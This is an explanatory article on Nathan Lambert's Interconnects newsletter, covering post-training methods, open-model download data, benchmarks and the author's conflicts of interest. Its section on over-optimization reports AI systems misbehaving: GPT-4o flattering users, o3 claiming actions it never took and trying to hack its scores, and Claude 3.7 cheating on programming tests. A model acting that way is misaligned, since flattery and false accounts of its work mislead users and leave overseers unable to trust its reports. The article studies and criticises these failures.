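# Interconnects: Nathan Lambert's newsletter on RLHF, open models and AI policy

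## What Interconnects is and who writes it

Interconnects is a newsletter and podcast about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, founded it and writes most of it. It is published on Substack, a newsletter platform, and had about 70,000 subscribers in June 2026. Its main subjects are the training that turns a raw language model into something usable, and the models that anyone can download and run. Lambert works on both for a living. He trained models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, until June 2026, and has run his own non-profit, Trillium Labs, since October 2026. Most of the newsletter's appeal is that few people who do this work write about it publicly every week. Because Lambert works in the field he covers, he often writes about his own models, his colleagues and, lately,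 companies that pay him.

### The models it covers

A language model works on text cut into small chunks called tokens. It predicts the next token from the ones so far, and repeats this step to produce a whole answer. Lambert gives this account in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), a lecture for newcomers. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, which doesn't always help the user. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

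Post-training is all the later training that makes the model a usable assistant, reasoner or agent. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides it into three methods. Supervised finetuning shows the model examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for output that passes a check, such as a correct sum or code that passes a software test. The term "post-training" came from OpenAI and became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

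Lambert classifies models by how much their developers release, both in the newsletter and in *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard. An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that other people can study or rebuild it. Ai2's Olmo is the usual example, and the programmer Simon Willison points out that Ai2 also publishes Olmo's checkpoints, the copies saved partway through training. A closed model, such as Claude, is available only through its developer's service. Some releases fall in between; Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

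Licences complicate this further. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, releases its open-weight models under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, wants companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

People often wrongly call all of these "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. So most "open" models in the news are only open-weight. Lambert is not always strict about the distinction either. His November 2026 *Interconnects* essay *Open-source AI without Jensen* switches between the two terms within a paragraph.

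### What a subscriber gets

According to its about page, Interconnects publishes one to three posts a week, and it put out ten items between 2 October and 14 November 2026. These included two essays on whether open models make hacking easier, a review of Meta's new models, a critique of a popular benchmark, a podcast episode, the launch notice for Trillium Labs, and number 25 of *Latest open artifacts*, Lambert and Florian Brand's series listing new open models and datasets. Reviews of new models draw some of the largest audiences. Brand also co-hosts the podcast, which Lambert (2026) described in *Podcast #21* as now monthly. Most of the essays also go out as audio, so the podcast feed has many more episodes than interviews. Play Podcasts listed 152 episodes by June 2026, with a median length of 12 minutes.

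Most of this is free. A paid subscription adds the paywalled essays, monthly roundups of models and datasets, a Discord server with more than 300 members, and invitations to dinners at AI conferences. Groups get a discount, from 10% for more than five seats up to 25% for more than 250. In November 2026 Lambert added the first research note for paying readers, on the size of the open model economy.

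Interconnects is a small business. In its *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert counted about 900 paying subscribers, a little over 1% of the total, and wrote that the company's bank account had hovered around $0 for months. The company spends its money on a small team and on AI services that cost hundreds of dollars a month. Lambert planned to put slightly more articles behind the paywall. He also planned to put all comments there, because popular posts were attracting a lot of low-quality replies, many of them obviously machine-written. He decided against making the newsletter his full-time job, partly because the finances were too risky and partly because he thought he would have more effect by building models and institutions than by commenting on them. He therefore still needs a day job, and the newsletter's history closely follows his jobs.

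### From hobby blog to Trillium Labs

Interconnects began as a hobby, under the name Democratizing Automation, while Lambert was a doctoral student at Berkeley working on robots and machine learning. The preview image of his *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) still loads from robotic.substack.com, a trace of that period.

Lambert arrived at Berkeley in August 2017 to study microscopic machines, and immediately decided that he should work on AI instead. By his own account in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he asked two of the university's best-known AI professors, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, to supervise him, and both said no. He got into AI through one of Levine's postdocs. The profile *Nathan Lambert* from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, also lists internships at Facebook AI and DeepMind.

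In May 2022 Lambert joined Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open AI models, and "wasted my time" there, he writes, until ChatGPT came out that November. His background in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then became useful. He wrote a blog post on RLHF that went viral, and Hugging Face had him form a team on the subject, called H4. He also began writing his hobby blog weekly.

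H4's best-known model was Zephyr-Beta, from autumn 2023. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of training on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate model to score them. Other researchers had published DPO that May, but for months nobody used it to train an influential model. Lambert wrote in *Tülu 3*, a 2024 post on a later project, that the breakthrough depended on a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments at each step of training. Chris Manning, a Stanford professor and one of the inventors of DPO, thanked Lambert for "saving" it. The newsletter regularly covers practical details like this one, a single setting that decides whether a method works and that no closed lab had any reason to publish.

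He moved to Ai2 in October 2023. There he made RewardBench, the first test for reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score answers. He helped with Tülu 2, an early large model to use DPO successfully, and by his own description "squeaked onto the papers" for the first Olmo. Tülu 3, in November 2024, was much more his own project. The team took Meta's Llama 3 base model and tried to post-train it better than Meta had, and their paper coined the term RLVR. To get that project and Olmo 2 finished, Lambert sent 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at the institute, which earned him an award as "The Cat Herder". Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, some months later than planned. He never got another big post-training project going after that, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving.

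Lambert's writing had become closely tied to his job at Ai2. In *Farewell Ai2*, he says people had told him they would not know of Ai2 without his posts, a claim he calls overblown but partly true. When he looked for a new job, few companies were keen for him to keep writing.

Trillium Labs launched on 2 October 2026 with Lambert as executive director. Its stated purpose is to build the open science of frontier AI, and in practice that means post-training. Lambert's reason for it is that the fully open recipes, with data and code that anyone can reuse, have fallen about as far behind the closed labs as they ever have been. In his November talk at Cornell he argued that complete post-training at the frontier is slipping out of reach of outsiders because of what it costs, much as the earlier stage of training had by 2023. He called this solvable with a lot of funding. The questions he considers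 neglected give some idea of what such a lab might work on: how to give a model a personality and what that does to its safety, how to build training environments in the open, and how the results of reinforcement learning change with scale. He already supervises research on the first of these at MATS. (The about page has not quite caught up. Its opening puts him at Trillium, and a line further down still has him training models at Ai2.)

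### How the posts and interviews come about

Lambert has long experience of the kind of work done at frontier AI labs, though at a smaller scale, which is a lot more than most commentators have. The newsletter's Substack blurb oversells this as a view "from inside the frontier AI labs". Lambert himself writes that Ai2's models were obviously far from the frontier in performance, even among models of the same size. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who once led work on ChatGPT, has called Interconnects the best blog on RLHF.

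Much of the rest comes from Lambert's contacts. According to Play Podcasts' *Interconnects* listing, a conversation with Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads another fully open project, led to an essay predicting that companies would eventually pool money for a shared set of open models. In May 2026 Lambert published notes from inside Chinese AI labs. A large share of the core contributors there are active students, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, according to the text on Castbox's *Interconnects* page. This reporting is useful, but readers have to take Lambert's word for much of it.

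He also pays for and uses every major AI product, so his model reviews draw on daily use as well as published scores. He writes the prose himself. He uses language models for copy editing, applying the changes by hand, and occasionally for title suggestions. He pays ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, to generate the voiceovers. For at least one interview, *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, software produced the transcript and Claude cleaned it up.

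Before the monthly show with Brand, Lambert co-hosted The Retort with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who took his Berkeley doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology. They mostly discussed the news. The numbered interviews are more technical. Finbarr Timbers, a reinforcement learning researcher, came on in December 2024 and again in June 2026, the second time for Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Timbers had read widely in the technical reports that labs publish with new models, and he and Lambert discussed what it would take to bring an Olmo-style recipe up to the frontier. Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia explained the Nemotron project's history and plans, and why a chip company gives models away. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued with Lambert about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Interconnects'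 *Interviews* page for December 2024 to October 2026 includes the builders of Olmo 2, Nemotron, Arcee's Trinity and Ant Group's open models, but nobody speaking for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Interests to weigh

Lambert's most obvious conflict of interest is that he reports on a field in which his own models compete. When Ai2 released Olmo 3, Interconnects published the announcement as a post titled *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*. That post is clearly not independent coverage, but the conflict is harder to judge in posts about other people's models.

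In spring 2025, Lambert argued in *Interconnects* that many Western companies were unwilling to use Chinese open models, which left a huge opening for permissively licensed Western ones. He listed OLMo first among these and disclosed his interest ("OLMo, of course, I'm biased"). But his evidence was too thin to establish a conclusion so convenient for his employer. It consisted of what he had seen at companies where he had worked, what he had heard about others, and how many people agreed with him on social media. He conceded that he might have the size of the effect wrong.

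The same post opened with a correction. In his review *Qwen 3: The new open standard*, which Interconnects dates to 28 April 2025, Lambert had made a basic mistake about openness by misstating which versions Alibaba released. Alibaba had not published the base models for the 32-billion-parameter version or the largest one. With a base model, researchers can run their own post-training from the start and see what each step does, but with only the finished model, they have to start from the post-training Alibaba has already done. Lambert called the error important, said it had real consequences for research, and corrected it where regular readers would see it.

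Since June 2026, Lambert has also been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, an American company that builds open-weight models, and to Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data made by human experts. He announced both agreements to readers, said he had signed them to learn how frontier labs do post-training, and promised to quit if he ever felt unable to speak his mind. The Arcee interview came out in January, before the agreement. By September investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026), so praise for American open models now helps a client with a large financial stake in them. Mercor's interest is less obvious, but the December 2026 podcast had a segment on whether American data companies, of which Mercor is one, should sell to China.

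His standing disclosures are better than those of most newsletters. He invests only in index funds, stays out of funding rounds for companies in his field, takes no advertising, and lists an advisory job he held in 2024 with Tola Capital, an investment firm. But he gives no amounts and does not say whether Arcee and Mercor pay him in cash or shares, which would greatly affect how much he gains if they do well.

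The statement also covers only Lambert. Brand, who co-writes the series on new open models, works at Prime Intellect, as Lambert mentioned in passing on the December episode. Prime Intellect trains open models and sells the computing power and tools for post-training them. Intel Capital, one of its investors, puts the company's annualized revenue at over $100 million. Lambert also doesn't name Trillium's funders in the statement. Naming them is probably the most useful addition he could make, because he writes about how governments should treat open models and his lab needs a lot of money to build them.

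## How the newsletter explains post-training

Lambert's posts on post-training usually react to something a lab has just released, so they are quick and sometimes wrong. His book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), explains the same methods more slowly, with derivations and code. He started it in May 2024, added some material from the blog, and published it in print in July 2026. It also has a free web edition and an accompanying lecture course. He is already considering a second edition that would present it as a book on post-training, because RLHF is now only one part of the subject.

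### Learning from preferences

RLHF starts from people's choices between answers. Someone can read two explanations of opportunity cost and pick the better one, even though nobody can write a formula for a good explanation. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number.

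Lambert uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for pairwise comparisons. It puts the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer at σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is an answer's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had picked the other answer, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would shift the scores much more. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results because only the difference matters, so a score of 1.2 is neither good nor bad by itself.

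The language model then practises writing answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. Without it, the model can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. In one of Lambert's examples, the model just repeats the word "Javascript". A large β prevents this but also keeps the model from learning much.

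### Removing the reward model

The usual algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to generate new answers and score them throughout training. Many open projects struggled to get it working in 2023. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert derives the alternative, DPO, from the same objective.

The objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling factor, Z, is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the solution also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

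r = β log(model's probability / starting probability) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)])

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under the starting model. Developers can minimize this loss on a fixed set of answer pairs, without training a separate reward model or generating new answers.

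The drawback is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. A model that doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's gets the same loss as a model that halves the chosen answer's probability and cuts the rejected one's to an eighth. In the second case, the good answer has become less likely. Lambert shows a small Olmo run in which the gap widened while the probability of the chosen answers could still fall.

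Lambert thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one, partly because a fixed dataset has limited coverage. He is a credible judge, since he became known for his work on DPO and still used it in Olmo 3. He also thinks the many published variants of DPO matter far less than the base model and the data.

AI feedback has replaced much of the human labelling. In most DPO data, a strong model now picks the better answer, a practice that the UltraFeedback dataset helped start in 2023. For Olmo 3, Lambert's team used synthetic pairs in which a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a much weaker model wrote the rejected one.

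### Rewards from checking the answer

RLVR suits tasks where a program can check the answer, so no one needs to model preferences. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert's team kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. Training this way with PPO, after preference tuning, improved scores on targeted tasks such as grade-school maths while other skills held steady. The team acknowledged that earlier work had done the same for maths alone, and extended the method to several kinds of task within a general training recipe.

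In *Lecture 5*, Lambert uses the sum of all prime numbers below 20 as an example. The model samples an answer, including its reasoning. A program extracts the final number and checks whether it is 77. The reward is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. The update then makes the rewarded answer more likely, and the process repeats. For code, the program might check whether a function returns 55 as the tenth Fibonacci number.

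Even simple checks can go wrong, because a correct answer may be written as .05, 1/20 or 5E-02, and a naive program would reject two of these. In *Thoughts on reasoning*, Lambert noted that OpenAI used a specialized language model to extract answers, and suggested that people replicating its work start with ordinary Python code.

The update also depends on whether an answer was better than expected. PPO estimates this with a second model kept in memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more likely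 and the other six less likely.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The Olmo 3 team dropped such groups and sampled new ones to fill the batch. Other teams test the questions beforehand and keep those the model gets right roughly 20% to 80% of the time. Generating the answers is the slow part, so in the Olmo 3 run, the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time.

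### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Interconnects published *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* the next day. OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could answer better by reasoning at length first, but OpenAI had not explained how to train such a model. DeepSeek published a technical report, but left out most details about its data.

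DeepSeek first ran reinforcement learning directly on its V3 base model, with no supervised finetuning beforehand. The result, R1-Zero, wrote longer and more accurate answers as training went on, over thousands of updates. Tülu 3 had normally used hundreds. But R1-Zero sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, so DeepSeek used it mainly to produce training data for R1, which it built in four stages:

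1. Supervised finetuning of the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero.
2. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Most of the learning came from rewarding correct answers, with further rewards for the right format and for staying in the language of the question. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result.
3. Rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers and DeepSeek finetunes it on the good ones. This stage used about 600,000 reasoning answers and 200,000 general ones.
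4. More reinforcement learning, on a mix of checkable problems and ordinary preference training.

Lambert argued that the rewards and the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. He also predicted that other labs would build on this recipe immediately, and Alibaba's large Qwen 3 models did use a similar series of stages three months later. He expected most researchers to skip the R1-Zero step, since R1 could now supply the starting data, but Open-Reasoner-Zero published the data and code for such a run within a month.

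### Guessing at OpenAI's methods

In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q\* that could solve some maths problems. The method was secret, but two days later Lambert (2023) proposed an explanation in *The Q\* hypothesis*. He suggested that OpenAI had a model write out a branching tree of reasoning steps, graded the branches with a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole answer, and trained on the graded data. He also suggested that AI did the labelling, which would explain the "vast computing resources" in the report.

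The guess was reasonable, because OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* had already described a model, trained with step-by-step feedback, that solved 78% of a sample from a hard maths test. Lambert kept the guess in his first post on o1, where he assumed that the model was rewarded for individual steps and ran a search when answering.

In December 2024, Lambert dropped the idea that OpenAI's o1 used search. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued that o1 could simply be one model writing one long chain of thought, trained mostly on whether its final answers were right. Lambert had some evidence from his own team's work. When they ran Tülu 3's RLVR training for longer than was useful, the model started writing things like "wait, let me check that".

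Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (20 December 2024) applied the same argument to o1's successor, under the heading "still no tree search". François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles that o3 had just done well on, had speculated that the model searched through possible chains of thought. The cost seemed to support him, but sampling many answers in parallel and taking the most common one would explain it without tree search. At about $5,000 per puzzle and o1's price of $60 per million tokens, o3 would have produced some 80 million tokens per puzzle, far too many for a single chain. The testers had drawn 1,024 samples per puzzle, which works out to about 78,000 tokens each, or nearer 55,000 by token counts that Lambert added later.

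Lambert's Q* post was most accurate about synthetic data, since R1 learned from huge numbers of machine-written answers. He was also right that reinforcement learning on reasoning would matter and that maths was the place to start. He was wrong about tree search and process reward models. He also guessed that the training would use only stored data, but R1 kept generating new answers. He corrected the main mistake seven weeks before R1 came out, and admitted in a footnote that he had fallen for the search idea himself.

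R1 shows that a lab can build a strong reasoning model without tree search, but that doesn't establish what Q* was. Lambert's most direct evidence about o3 was that OpenAI employees described it as just a model trained with reinforcement learning.

In his 2023 post on Q*, Lambert complained that a single score for a whole answer gives little information about which parts were good. Xiaomi took a different approach to this problem with MiMo-V2-Flash, from December 2025. It trained a specialist model for each domain, then had a single student model learn from the specialists' feedback on every token. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use this method, and Lambert presented it in November 2026 as the year's typical recipe.

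### When the reward stops measuring the goal

All of these methods can fail through over-optimization, where a model keeps earning more reward, even on new prompts, but its behaviour gets worse because the reward no longer matches what people wanted. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples.

In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. The decline began later when the language model was optimized against a bigger reward model.

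On 25 April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that validated almost anything users said. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had overpowered the main rewards. Benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version. Expert testers thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning improves whichever reward is easiest to increase, and a model can easily learn to agree with people.

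Checkable rewards fail differently. *OpenAI's o3: Over-optimization is back and weirder than ever*, published the same month, discussed a finding by the AI research group Transluce that o3 claimed to have taken actions it had never taken. Lambert guessed that the training system had sometimes mistaken a fake tool call for a real one and rewarded it, which is plausible, but only OpenAI could confirm it. In *The art of the model*, he gave a similar explanation for why Anthropic's Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks: in training it had passed tests that didn't cover the actual job.

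Lambert was too relaxed about this at first. He wrote that the new over-optimization made models worse at language and at explaining themselves, but not at getting results. Yet his post also mentioned that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had caught o3 trying to "hack" its scores, and a model that games a test hasn't done the task. In his later lecture on over-optimization, he says plainly that models exploit graders and tools instead of solving problems. In his lecture on reasoning models, he still says that maths and code avoid RLHF's reward hacking. That is fair for a sum of primes, where the check covers everything that matters, but much less true of a large software project.

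### Testing reward models

Lambert's first RewardBench helps developers judge a reward model before they pay to train against it. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often the reward model scores the better answer higher.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether RewardBench scores predict how well a language model performs after training. They trained the same language model against different reward models, then had people vote on the results on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. They were launching a rival benchmark, so they had a reason to find fault. Still, running the full training and asking real users is the right test, and the result is serious evidence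 against RewardBench.

Lambert's team responded with a harder version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unseen questions from real users. The reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. One section tests ties, where several answers are equally good. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, a reward model should score "red" and "green" well above a wrong answer without strongly preferring either.

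The new scores are a good predictor of how well a reward model chooses the best of several finished answers. They are helpful for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning, but not sufficient. The reward model should also come from the same family as the model being trained, since a mismatch can make the results much worse. Malik and colleagues also found that training a reward model on the same data more than once can help, whereas Lambert's book describes a single pass as the usual practice.

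### Character and the open questions

GPT-4o's sycophancy was a failure of personality, which is one reason Lambert wants more research on character training. He disagrees with the many people who dismissed RLHF as "just style" in 2023. He argues that style is a large part of what people value in a model, and says many attribute the popularity of Llama 3's chat version to its personality. He also points out that preference tuning did more than change Tülu 3's tone, because it improved the model's maths and coding.

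*Open Character Training* (2025) is one example of this research. The researchers wrote a constitution, a statement of how the assistant should behave, for each of 11 personas. They used the constitutions to generate pairs of answers for DPO, then finetuned the models on synthetic text in which the models reflect on themselves. They tested this method on three small open-weight models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so a university group could afford to repeat the work.

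Lambert also argues that developers should publish model specifications, documents that say how their models are supposed to behave. If a developer has written that its model shouldn't flatter people, outsiders can tell that flattery is a training failure. Otherwise they have to guess whether the developer wanted it. A specification doesn't make the model comply, so people still need to test for the behaviour it describes.

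Character training was one of six topics that Lambert called vastly underexplored in November 2026. The others were open training environments, scaling, how to control the amount of reasoning a model does, what determines performance when many models work together, and how to design the harness, the software that manages what a model sees and which tools it can use. These are gaps in the published research, and the closed labs may well have answers they haven't shared.

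Some of these gaps will be much harder for outsiders to fill than others. Lambert cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing at the start of 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026. At Microsoft AI, a typical software engineering attempt during training takes 93 minutes and 249 turns. A small group can study a model's personality or its harness despite having a much smaller budget, but it would probably need far more money to work out how reinforcement learning behaves at the largest scales.

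## How it measures open models and campaigns for American ones

Lambert has argued since 2025 that American developers are losing the open-model field to Chinese ones, and Interconnects has put a lot of work into collecting data to show it. The largest such project, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and measured how often people downloaded, adapted and ran them.

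### Counting downloads

Most of the data comes from Hugging Face, which counts any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a script. Hugging Face supplied monthly figures for six large developers from November 2023 to July 2025. Since then, Lambert and Brand have used their own program to record the running total of downloads for every public model each day. They leave out image generators and other systems that don't write text. To see which models people build on, they also count adapted versions that users upload, ignoring those with five downloads or fewer and copies that only repackage a model to run on a home computer. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

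| Developer's region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese total, with 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. Qwen's rise started with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Its share of newly adapted models grew from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. DeepSeek leads only among models with more than 250 billion parameters, where it has 47% of downloads.

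Downloads are a crude measure of use. A company might download a model once and serve a million customers with it. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds thousands of downloads a year. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of all downloads, so the totals mostly reflect small models.

The dates are also less certain than they look. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data, and their charts show China overtaking the US almost exactly when the filtering stops. Some of the sixfold growth in the following year may be spikes that they would have removed from the earlier data. They also give two totals, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion", without explaining the difference.

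The overall shift toward Chinese models is much better supported, because other measures also show it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models' share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. That data covers only the ten most-used open models each month, but this limit is unlikely to account for such a large shift.

For comparing individual models, Lambert and Brand introduced the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

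RAM = a model's downloads after t days / downloads of the 10th-ranked model of similar size after t days

Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week. The tenth-ranked model in its size class had about 24,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored about 7. Comparing models within a size class is fairer than comparing a small model with a huge one, but the score can be misleading for models that start slowly. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the monitoring period, but by 23 May 2026 it was the fourth most downloaded model in the largest size class.

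In the *Latest open artifacts* series, Brand and Lambert pick out new releases by hand, including ones that don't stand out in national download totals because they are too recent or too specialized to have many users. According to Interconnects' list of its 2026 posts, they recommend an "underrated" 1-billion-parameter model from LiquidAI in one issue, and cover the Indian developer Sarvam and a transcription model from Cohere in another.

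### What DeepSeek V3 cost

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

Many people took this figure as the price of building a model close to the frontier. It covers only the final training run, which took about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek itself said the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

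Lambert listed the missing costs in a January 2025 post. Labs test ideas on many small models before they commit to a large one, and he guessed that these experiments used two to four times as much computing as the final run. DeepSeek also had to pay for well over a hundred technical staff, electricity, and chips, which a lab has to buy or rent all year round. He thought running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million, or even over $1 billion, rather than $5.5 million.

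The two numbers measure different things, since a year's spending also pays for other models and for equipment that lasts several years. Lambert had no access to DeepSeek's accounts. But anyone setting up a similar lab has to pay the yearly cost, so his number is the relevant one for his campaign.

### Llama 4 and gpt-oss

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on the voting site Chatbot Arena. An "experimental chat version", tuned for conversation, had earned that rank, and Meta didn't release it. Lambert called the advertised results fake. When the Arena tested the version people could download, it came about 32nd.

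Willison pointed out that Arena scores influenced billions of dollars of investment. He was discussing *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 68-page critique of the Arena by researchers from several institutions, including Ai2, Lambert's employer at the time. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4. A developer that publishes only the best of 27 scores will get a flattering result through luck alone.

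The ATOM data shows Llama's share of OpenRouter use falling from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August, where zero means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. Part of the fall may have come before Llama 4. Older Llama models were still the basis for about a tenth of new adapted versions.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, from August 2025, did much better. Lambert welcomed them in a post titled *gpt-oss: OpenAI validates the open ecosystem (finally)*. OpenAI released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use and sell them freely. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters, compared with 109 billion for the smallest Llama 4, and runs on a good laptop. After six months, the larger gpt-oss had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size. Lambert has suggested that companies may like gpt-oss because they want cheap models that can use software tools.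 But OpenAI didn't release the base models, so gpt-oss is less useful for the post-training research he cares about most.

Lambert judges models on more than scores. He asks whether people can get the model that the developer advertised, run it on hardware they have, and use it without needing legal advice. He called Muse Spark Open, with which Meta returned to open weights in October 2026, the strongest American open model by quite some margin, but criticized its licence. Companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy it, products have to display "Built with Muse", and it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on its output. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence, and he is probably right, but large companies' lawyers may be more cautious.

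### When the benchmark changes

In October 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked about fourth on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index, and the same Kimi model ranked behind eight closed models.

Version 5 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Open models do worst on the science tests. On one of them, Kimi was about 20 points behind Astra, according to Moonshot's own figures.

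Lambert wrote that people want a single number to quote from such an index, but that every way of combining the tests favours some kinds of model. He thought version 5 measured where the closed labs were heading, and could miss the routine work that companies will buy open models to do. He also disliked the move to private test questions. They are harder to train for, but outsiders can't find the mistakes in them, which is often how public benchmarks improve.

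He has an obvious reason to dislike an index that makes open models look worse, but he also said the previous version had made them look too good, and there was evidence for this. Willison had noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2, a model almost 28 times its size. Willison thought this showed how astonishing the small model was. It may also mean that the index no longer measured the advantages of a larger model.

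The objection to private tests is weaker. Lambert himself says that the best open models "benchmax a little", meaning that their developers train towards the benchmarks, and that the worst do it a lot. Hidden questions are one of the few defences against this. An index could keep its current questions private and publish them when it replaces them, so that people could check them for errors.

### How far behind the open models are

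In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the gap between open and closed models was holding steady at about six months and would most likely be six to nine months in the future. He thinks open labs are very good at keeping pace on established benchmarks, above all in coding, where public data is plentiful and a program can check the answers. Closed models hold up better when a user keeps bringing new kinds of problems. He therefore expects office workers to keep paying for closed assistants, while companies use open models for repetitive jobs where they can train a small model on their own data, run it cheaply and keep control of it. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), he objected to treating the gap as a single distance because that hides which abilities open models have matched.

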